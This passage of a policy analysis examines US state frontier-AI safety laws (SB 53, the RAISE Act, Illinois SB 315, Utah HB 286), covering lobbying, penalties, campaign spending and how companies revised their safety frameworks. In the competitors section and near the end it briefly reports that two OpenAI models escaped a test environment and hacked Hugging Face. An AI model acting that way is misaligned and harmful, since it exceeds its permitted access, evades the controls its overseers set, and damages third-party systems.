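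Companies could oppose the bill without saying so publicly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry, which had complained in opinion articles in 2024, was now making most of its complaints in Wiener's office. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against the bill. Google is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, which opposed both SB 53 and SB 315, but a partner may disagree with its trade group about a particular bill. Meta showed its views more clearly in August 2025, when it launched a political group in California to discourage AI regulation.

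Andreessen Horowitz openly opposed the bills. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued on the firm's behalf that proposals in California and New York imposed costs far beyond those states. They thought this might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade.

By the time Illinois considered SB 315, the largest developers and their trade groups openly disagreed. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill and that Anthropic helped shape its amendments. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

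A company's endorsement of a bill doesn't always mean it agrees with everything in the bill. OpenAI had earlier supported another Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, later said the company had never favored the liability shield and called its blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

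### How little the companies had to change

Large developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. In its letter of support, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety policies. Wiener also cited voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in his press release.

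European rules had reduced the extra cost further. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Transformer reported that most frontier companies except Meta had signed the code by September 2025. Signatories must write a safety framework and model cards but don't have to publish them in full. For these companies, SB 53 mainly added requirements to publish, protect whistleblowers and report separately to California.

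Lehane (2025) made the same comparison in an August 11 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the Code, which "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California."

The low cost of compliance explains why the companies fought SB 53 less fiercely than SB 1047, but it does not explain why OpenAI sought an exemption in Lehane's letter. If California's duties were nearly the same as Europe's, an exemption would have saved OpenAI little. OpenAI may have cared about the duties that Europe did not impose, or about the precedent of a state regulating frontier models at all.

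When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for more than the bill contained. It said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators should be able to update the rules. This counts against the idea that Anthropic supported the bill only because it was weak. But it made these requests five days before the final vote, too late to have much chance of changing the bill.

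The same reasoning helps explain why two developers could accept audits in Illinois. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. An audit is therefore less of a threat to a company whose framework is vague. Some frameworks contain promises that nobody could audit, such as a statement that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

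NetChoice (2026) nevertheless told Illinois legislators that the audits were impossible because there were no recognized standards or certified auditors. That was a reasonable description of the market in May 2026, but audits are not required until January 2028. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network said audits were too expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers, though the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His better argument was that fast-growing companies would soon exceed that threshold.

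### What a violation could cost

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that can face it has just over $500 million in annual revenue, so the most it can lose for one violation is:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company, which takes in about $500 million, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion. New York's $3 million maximum for a repeated violation is 0.6 percent for the smallest company and 0.03 percent for the larger one.

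Suppose the smallest company tests a new model for a week less than its framework promises. If the model accounts for a tenth of its revenue, the extra week of sales brings in about $960,000, almost as much as the maximum fine. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying that fine, the expected cost is $250,000, and the fine alone would not stop it.

Lawsuits by injured people could cost far more. SB 53 gives them no new right to sue, but Transformer noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. If a company broke a published promise and people died, the victims' families could use the promise as evidence of negligence. An award of $5 million to each of 51 families would total $255 million, or about half the smallest company's annual revenue. The families would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused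 the deaths.

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to put a dollar figure on. Customers and investors would learn from a state lawsuit that the company had misled the public about a catastrophic danger or broken its own safety rules. This would matter especially to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as leading AI developers were in 2026.

These risks make a violation more costly than the fine alone, but they gave companies little reason to oppose the law. Developers that had published safety policies could already face questions about them in court. Companies could also limit the new exposure, because the law lets them decide how much to promise. Their lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend vague wording, which lowers the legal risk but makes the framework less useful to everyone else.

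### One standard instead of many

OpenAI's clearest complaint in 2025 was having to follow different rules in different places. When it published Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and counted about 1,000 proposals in state legislatures. Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they signed either a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

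The EU's Code requires a safety framework, while OpenAI's existing federal agreement was with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for national security risks. Under Lehane's proposal, a company could have agreed to cooperate with such tests instead of following California's rules, even if the agreement did not require it to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers.

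Lehane argued that federal and international bodies could carry out reviews that no state could manage, including tests that need access to sensitive information. That is a good argument for leaving model testing to the federal government, but SB 53 did not ask California to test any models. He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. This objection applies to almost any rule for American developers, and it is weaker when the rule mostly concerns documents they already write.

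Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company wanted uniform rules. Transformer quoted his view that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and really wanted to "make the number of bills go down." California gave OpenAI very little of what it asked for, because SB 53 lets a federal rule replace only the incident reporting duties.

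OpenAI later acted more like a company that wanted uniform rules than Brundage had expected. Once SB 53 was law, the company pressed Hochul to align New York's bill with it, according to Terms.Law (2026). After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction," Andrews reported. Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the rewrite of New York's bill because it reduced the differences between the states.

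Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism." In a May 2026 interview with POLITICO, reposted by the advocacy group Encode, he said that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other" until their laws amounted to a national standard. The strategy gave OpenAI a reason to support a state law it might once have opposed, as long as it resembled the previous one.

Illinois tested how much uniformity mattered to companies by requiring an audit that the other states' laws did not. Kudon complained that the industry had wanted "three states all following the same framework" in the first year. OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway and described the three states' laws as the beginning of "a de facto national framework," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company evidently did not need identical laws, since one extra audit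 under the same framework is easier to manage than a second framework with different definitions and tests.

Terms.Law describes Anthropic's strategy as supporting a stronger bill in each successive state. The two companies could therefore both support the Illinois law, even though OpenAI wanted other states to copy it and Anthropic wanted them to go further.

### The hope for a federal law

OpenAI wanted federal preemption before California passed its frontier AI law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported in March that the company had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation." Leading the Future, a political network funded by Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president, also wants national rules that override state laws.

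The companies may therefore have accepted modest state laws in the hope of getting federal preemption in return, though state legislators could not offer it because only the federal government can preempt state law. The order of events also makes a deliberate trade less likely, since POLITICO described OpenAI's state campaign as a backup plan after its efforts in Washington had stalled.

A looser version of the idea is more plausible. If several large states pass similar laws that companies find acceptable, Congress has a text to copy and is less likely to write something stricter. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the state laws similarly, as a common baseline while the federal government worked towards a national standard. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of SB 315, also told WIRED that state laws made a federal law more likely, so companies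 hoping to escape state rules were not the only ones making this argument.

Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules, but it argued that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reported that after New York's law passed, Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two state laws should inspire Congress to "build on them." Both companies said publicly that they wanted a federal law, but neither publicly offered to support a state law in exchange for preemption.

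### Binding competitors

Anthropic was the most explicit about wanting the same rules for its competitors. It told California's legislators that, without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. With the law, it said, "all covered models will be legally held to this standard."

Suppose two companies each spend a month testing a model and writing up the results. If one stops, it can launch earlier and keep its bad results private, and the other will feel pressure to stop too. A law that binds both lets each continue without losing customers to the other. A company can sincerely want such a law for safety reasons and also benefit commercially, because its competitors will have to pay for work it already does.

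SB 53 solves only part of this problem. It protects a company from being undercut by rivals that hide their practices or break their promises, but a rival could still openly promise less, for example by writing a framework that requires just a week of testing.

SB 53 is poor evidence for the harsher theory that large companies support regulation to keep small ones out of the market. Anthropic supported the exemptions for smaller companies. In his letter, Lehane also asked California to exempt start-ups from burdens that larger companies could bear more easily. The rivals that face the strictest requirements under SB 53 are other large developers.

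The theory became more relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

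Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI's request fits two motives. A company that has just paid for expensive safeguards has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too, and after an embarrassing incident it has a reason to show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously.

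### Campaign money and Alex Bores

While OpenAI and Anthropic were endorsing state laws, people and companies in the industry were spending money on elections to influence how far regulation would go. They spent it mainly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman was funding opposition to state regulation while OpenAI's lobbyists praised state laws, but his donations were personal, so they do not prove that the company's endorsements were insincere.

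A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and also has funding from the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. At one point in June 2026, groups favoring more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups favoring lighter rules, according to Fortune (2026).

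The two sides fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future had called the earlier, stricter version of his bill an example of uninformed and bureaucratic state laws that would help China. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, eight times SB 53's maximum fine. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, while AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives $27.4 million for all the AI-related groups.

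Bores lost the June 2026 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39.1 percent. The AI money may have made the difference in such a close race, but other explanations are just as plausible. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that another super PAC, backed by Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was unlikely to scare future candidates away from the issue. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

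The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races also lost.

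AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' wins in safe seats are weak evidence of their influence. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups together won the races their candidates would have won anyway, while most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

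## Was dropping liability what made the difference?

Dropping liability probably helped these laws pass, but it was not enough by itself. In 2026, a Utah bill that created no liability for AI harm failed, while Illinois passed a stricter bill almost unanimously. The laws that passed also leave out more than liability, since none of them creates a new way for a court or an official to decide whether a company's safety measures are good enough.

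CSIS gives a general version of the usual explanation, saying that the strictest bills gained little support while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. It based this on a comparison of six state bills, which did not include Utah's.

### The bills side by side

The table lists the two versions of New York's RAISE Act separately because Governor Hochul would accept only the second. "New liability" means liability beyond ordinary negligence law.

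| Bill | New liability | Yearly audits | Limits on release | Companies with the main duties | Who could block it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes, enforced by the state | Yes | Yes | Those training a model for over $100 million | Governor Newsom | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No | No | No | Over $500 million in revenue | Governor Newsom | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
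| RAISE Act as passed, New York | No, but fines for unsafe releases | No | Yes | Over $100 million spent on training | Governor Hochul | Hochul signed it only in return for a rewrite |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | No | No | No | Over $500 million in revenue | Governor Hochul | Hochul signed it in March 2026 |
| HB 286, Utah | No | No | No | At least $500 million in revenue | House leaders, under White House pressure | Died in the House in March 2026 |
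| HB 4668, Michigan | None reported | Yes | None reported | Over $100 million spent on computing in a year | The legislature or the governor | Not close to passing in June 2026 |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | None reported | No | No | Over $500 million in revenue | The legislature or the governor | Still pending in June 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | No | Yes, from 2028 | No | Over $500 million in revenue | Governor Pritzker | Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

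All three enacted laws create no new liability, do not restrict model releases, and apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Because these features always appear together, the table cannot show which of them mattered. Utah's bill also had all three features, but it failed.

Massachusetts's bill closely follows SB 53, but Michigan's is more demanding. It would also cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing, if the developer had spent over $100 million in the past year. CSIS thinks Michigan's sponsors chose the $5 million threshold to cover cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1, and that they may have to give up this rule and the audits, as sponsors in California and New York did. Neither bill had failed by June 2026, so they offer little evidence about what makes a bill fail.

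"Dropping liability" is also slightly misleading, because none of these laws took away anyone's existing right to sue. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), for example, creates no private right to sue over violations but leaves all other legal remedies in place.

### How Utah's bill died

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former sales manager at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version that a House committee approved, would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Much of the wording came from SB 53.

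Fiefia also added rules on child safety. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have had to publish a plan to protect them. He was responding to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide.

In some ways the bill was stricter than SB 53. Companies would have had to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and a repeated violation could have cost them $3 million instead of $1 million. The whistleblower rules covered all employees, not just those responsible for handling serious safety risks. But only employees punished for speaking up would have gained a right to sue. The families of people harmed by a model would have had to rely on existing law.

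On January 27, a House committee supported the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5, the full House "circled" the bill, meaning it postponed debate without rejecting it.

A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent state leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The office gave no legal argument and suggested no changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks not to move the bill forward. An unnamed source told Axios that one official had said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

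The House postponed the bill a week before the memo, according to the dated actions in PRIA's private legislative tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) also reported that the bill had been stalled since early February. Some accounts get the order wrong, including UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), which placed the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside. The memo cannot have caused the postponement, but the earlier private conversations could have, since they apparently began at about the same time as the postponement.

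The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 3, and on March 6 the House struck its enacting clause, the words that would have given it legal force. BillTrack50, another tracker, lists it among the House bills that did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) later reported that the bill had died in the Senate, but it never left the House.

**Why Utah's leaders gave way.** House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing rules that touched on national security. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security, but he did not explain how the bill threatened it. Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reported that Republican leaders were wary of regulating how companies develop AI because companies might leave the country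 for laxer laws. Fiefia replied that his bill did not regulate development and only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe.

Schultz did not oppose every AI rule. While HB 286 was waiting on the House calendar, the House passed another of Fiefia's bills, on chatbots that imitate friends or romantic partners. The White House had also promised to leave state child safety laws alone, so the child protection plan should have made HB 286 easier for the White House to accept.

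A wish for uniform laws doesn't explain the opposition very well either. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article defending the bill, noted that Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had praised Hochul for bringing New York's bill closer to SB 53. Fiefia's bill had been close to SB 53 from the start. The White House may have objected to a provision that went further than California's law, but if so, it could have asked him to remove it.

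Some conservatives sided with Fiefia. In the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the bill created no new agency and gave trial lawyers no new right to sue. He argued that the administration should have proposed fixes if it thought the bill was flawed. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also said that AI regulation should be left to the states, but the legislature never sent him the bill.

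In the toy example of bargaining, the governor wants a law with a strictness of 3, so the sponsor can get a signature by weakening the bill. In Utah, the White House seems to have wanted a strictness of 0, meaning no law. Conceding on liability would not have helped, because Fiefia's bill had no new liability to remove and the White House was not asking for a weaker bill. The White House had no formal veto, but it did not need one once Utah House leaders were unwilling to call a vote.

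In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but sponsoring HB 286 evidently did not ruin his standing with Republicans. In September, Cox called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, two of the main parts of the bill (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). By then, he was asking Congress for a national framework.

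### Why a stricter bill passed in Illinois

Two months after Utah's bill died, Illinois legislators passed a bill with all of SB 53's requirements plus yearly audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate on May 21 and 110 to 0 in the House on May 27. The sponsors included John Curran and Tony McCombie, the Republican leaders of the two chambers.

Republican legislators were therefore not opposed to such laws on principle. But voting yes was less politically risky for Republicans in Illinois than in Utah. Illinois Democrats had large enough majorities in both chambers to pass the bill without them, while Utah's Republican leaders would have been responsible for passing a law that a Republican president opposed.

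The bill also moved quickly. Although it had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the placeholder title "Business-Tech", senators filed four amendments to it between May 11 and May 21, and the House voted six days after the Senate. Opponents had little time to organize, but the trade groups that disliked the audits did testify.

Illinois legislators had several other AI bills to choose from that year, and these took very different positions on liability:

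- **SB 3444** would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.
- **SB 3261** would have required safety and child protection plans. According to Fortune (2026), it would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.
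- **SB 3502** set out rules for suing AI developers over defective products. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* shows that it went to a Senate committee in February 2026.
- **SB 315**, the bill that became law, neither created new liability for harm nor removed any.

Anthropic had supported SB 3261, and OpenAI had supported SB 3444 before disowning the bill's liability shield in May (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). SB 315 left liability alone, so both companies could agree on it and legislators did not have to choose between them.

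This is some of the best evidence that liability affected which bill passed, because the same legislature considered the alternatives in the same year. But it suggests that removing liability was as contentious as adding it. It also shows that large developers would accept outside audits starting in 2028, which California had not required. Legislators who assume that only the weakest disclosure bill can pass may give up more than they need to.

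### What else had changed since the veto

Several other explanations for the success of SB 53 and the later laws have nothing to do with liability.

It would have been awkward for Newsom to reject a bill built on an expert report he had requested. This probably made a real difference in California, but the request did not commit him to any particular bill, and the report was also favorable to the outside checks that Wiener later removed. Nor does it explain New York and Illinois, where the governors could instead start from a text that another Democratic governor had already signed.

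**The law spared smaller companies.** The $500 million revenue threshold made it easy to answer the complaint that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. But the trade groups still opposed SB 53, and HB 286 failed despite the threshold. The threshold probably helped, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome anywhere.

**Congress had not acted.** When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Congress had not acted in 2024 either, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so inaction alone cannot explain why the next bill did better. The Senate removed one threat to state laws when it voted against a moratorium in July 2025. But by February 2026 the White House was trying to stop state laws one at a time, so federal inaction helped only states whose leaders were willing to ignore the White House.

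**Companies were already doing most of what SB 53 required.** This kept the cost of compliance low. But CSIS notes that 20 leading AI companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, four months before SB 1047 was vetoed, promising to manage severe risks and withhold models that posed unacceptable ones. Many later signed Europe's code of practice too, but the bigger change was that SB 53 required less than SB 1047, closer to what companies had already promised. Utah's HB 286 had much the same requirements, so this explanation does not account for the outcome there.

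*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes a similar retreat in other areas of AI policy. After governors vetoed or derailed broad bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for biased systems, state lawmakers returned with narrower ones. This suggests that the shift from SB 1047 to SB 53 was part of a wider change in what sponsors thought governors would sign, not only a response to one objection about catastrophic harm.

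### What the polls asked

The public may also have become more worried about AI, which would have made a second veto riskier for Newsom. The polls that advocates cited during the 2026 debates cannot test this, because they do not compare opinion before and after the 2024 veto. All three produced a figure of 90 percent, but in answer to different questions:

| When advocates or reporters cited it | Who was polled | What the question was about | Result |
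|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Utah voters | Support for HB 286 | 90 percent in favor |
| February 2026 | Americans nationally | Whether Congress should put chatbot harms to minors ahead of preempting state AI laws | 90 percent said yes, including 89 percent of Trump supporters |
| April 2026 | People in Illinois | Whether AI companies should be exempt from liability | 90 percent opposed an exemption |

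The first figure comes from Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, an announcement of the bill. The bill's sponsor had an interest in a high number, and support depends heavily on how the pollster describes the bill. A description that mentions protecting children will get more support than one that mentions fines for American companies.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that had criticized Trump's AI policy, conducted the national poll. Its question set a danger to children against preemption, a legal idea many people have never thought about, so almost anyone would choose to protect the children. Someone could give that answer and still want Congress to replace state AI laws later.

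The Illinois figure comes from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, cited it while opposing SB 3444, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question's phrase "exempt from liability" sounds like a special favor, so it probably produced more opposition than a question explaining that companies would have to publish safety documents in return. But the wording at least matched the main effect of SB 3444, which would have exempted companies from some liability.

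None of the three questions asked people to choose between disclosure and liability. If anything, the Illinois result is evidence against public opinion having led legislators to drop liability, because voters seemed to want companies to remain responsible for harm. Utah's experience also shows that popular support does little for a proposal when the people who schedule votes don't want one.

### What so few cases can prove

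Leaving out new liability does not guarantee that a transparency bill will pass. HB 286 left it out and still failed, even with a sponsor from the majority party. A bill also does not have to be as light as SB 53 to pass, as SB 315 shows.

Whether dropping liability was necessary is harder to establish. Michigan's and Massachusetts's bills were still pending in June 2026, which leaves six versions with a clear outcome. Governors accepted three, while the other three were vetoed, rewritten or left to die. SB 1047 was the only one that would have created new liability. Suppose liability had no effect and the three failures fell at random among the six. SB 1047 would still have been one of them half the time:

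3 failures ÷ 6 versions = 0.5

The pattern is a little stronger if the test is whether a bill limited releases, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both did. The chance that both would land among the three failures is:

3/6 × 2/5 = 0.2

A pattern that would occur by chance one time in five is weak evidence. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because it assumes the cases are independent. Hochul copied California's text, and Illinois drew on both earlier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which later bills moved towards a text that had already succeeded. If so, California's success partly explains the other two.

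Comparisons within a state are more informative, and New York's is the cleanest because Governor Hochul dealt with both versions of the bill within a few months. The June version did not make developers pay damages for harm, but she still removed its ban on dangerous releases and its requirement that safeguards be adequate. Her objections therefore cannot have been about liability alone.

California's evidence is more ambiguous. Wiener softened SB 1047's liability rules in August 2024, but Newsom still vetoed the bill, and his stated reasons did not mention liability. But opponents had repeatedly complained about the liability rules. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener had also dropped the release limits, the shutdown requirement and the audits, and Newsom had received his experts' report. Nobody can tell from the outcome which of these changes was enough, or whether Newsom would have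 signed SB 53 with a modest liability rule attached.

A better explanation is that the two governors resisted having the state decide how safe a model must be. Liability requires that decision after harm occurs and a release ban requires it beforehand, but a disclosure law does not require it. Illinois's audits also fit this explanation, because the auditor does not judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

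This explanation fits New York well and is consistent with California, but it is based on the choices of two Democratic governors between 2024 and 2026. It would be doubtful if a governor signed a law with a real safety standard under similar conditions, or vetoed a bill that simply copied SB 53. It also applies only when whoever can block a bill is willing to consider it, which was not the case in Utah.

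### Judging a bill's chances in advance

At the end of January 2026, HB 286 looked likely to pass. It had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state, a unanimous committee vote and reported support from 90 percent of voters. It spared start-ups and created no liability for harm. Based on these facts, a forecaster would probably have given it better odds than an Illinois bill with mandatory audits.

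The better starting point is to identify everyone who can stop the bill, including legislative leaders who can avoid holding a vote, and find out whether they would accept any version of it. Past vetoes, commissioned reports and signed laws are useful evidence of what a governor wants. Committee votes are much weaker evidence, because members can support a bill in committee without defending it against a governor or a president. The White House's position matters especially in states where the president's party controls the legislature. Utah was not the only such case, according to Model Republic, which reported that White House officials had also contacted Florida legislators to oppose an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis.

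If a deal is possible, a bill's text becomes more useful for predicting whether it will become law. Bills that make companies follow their own safety plans have a better record than bills that let the state reject those plans as inadequate. Wording that another state has enacted also helps, as does support from the large developers the law would cover. None of these guarantees passage, and Massachusetts's bill, which follows SB 53 closely, was still pending in June 2026.

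Fiefia will have another chance to pass HB 286 when he joins Utah's Senate in 2027. If he reintroduces it, its chances will probably depend less on small changes in wording than on whether the White House still objects and Utah's leaders are still willing to defer.

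## What have the laws achieved since SB 53 took effect?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so the evidence covers eleven months in one state. Large developers have published safety frameworks that the state can now fine them for breaking, and a watchdog group has used one of these frameworks to accuse OpenAI of a violation. But the law did not make companies report the year's best-known AI break-ins. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over such incidents in November, the complaint cited much older laws.

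### Which companies published frameworks

Most leading developers had a framework before SB 53 required one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, when most such risk management was still voluntary. The law therefore did little to create these frameworks, and its main contribution was to make the promises in them enforceable.

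*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Six of the developers issued new versions in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. OpenAI's latest version in the collection dates from before the law took effect. SB 53 may not apply to all of these companies, and it does not require the ones it covers to identify themselves.

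Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it or sends the state the confidential reports that the law also requires.

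### How the frameworks changed

Large developers must now publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, commitment by commitment, and recorded each change in how a commitment binds the company, such as a change to its scope or to the threshold that triggers it. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction.

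Anthropic's version 3.0, for instance, made 86 such changes. The company's account clearly identified 28 of them, mentioned 31 only in general terms and left out 27. The share that a reader could not clearly identify was therefore:

(31 + 27) ÷ 86 = 0.67, or 67 percent

Anthropic's account left out some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

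The table gives Zhu's counts for revisions published since SB 53 took effect. It leaves out those that Anthropic published with every edit marked.

| Company | Changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New commitments | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48 percent |
| Meta | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67 percent |
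| Microsoft | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86 percent |
| Naver | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71 percent |
| xAI | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | xAI published no account |

Companies did not explain their revisions more fully after the law began requiring a justification. Among revisions published with an explanation, readers could not clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three from before the requirement and 67 percent in the five from after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made explanations worse, but they provide no evidence that it improved them.

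Zhu also found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings were about 48 percent of all changes. Companies were less open about the weakenings, 70 percent of which readers could not clearly identify, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

These percentages are approximate. Zhu wrote the rules for classifying the changes, and language models did the first classification and all the independent checks. Two other models classified a sample and found slightly fewer changes that readers could not identify, but the same general pattern.

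Some thresholds also became less specific. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates," while announcing that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. Outsiders could have roughly tested a model against the old wording, but would struggle to do so with the new wording.

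The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine AI companies on safety. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

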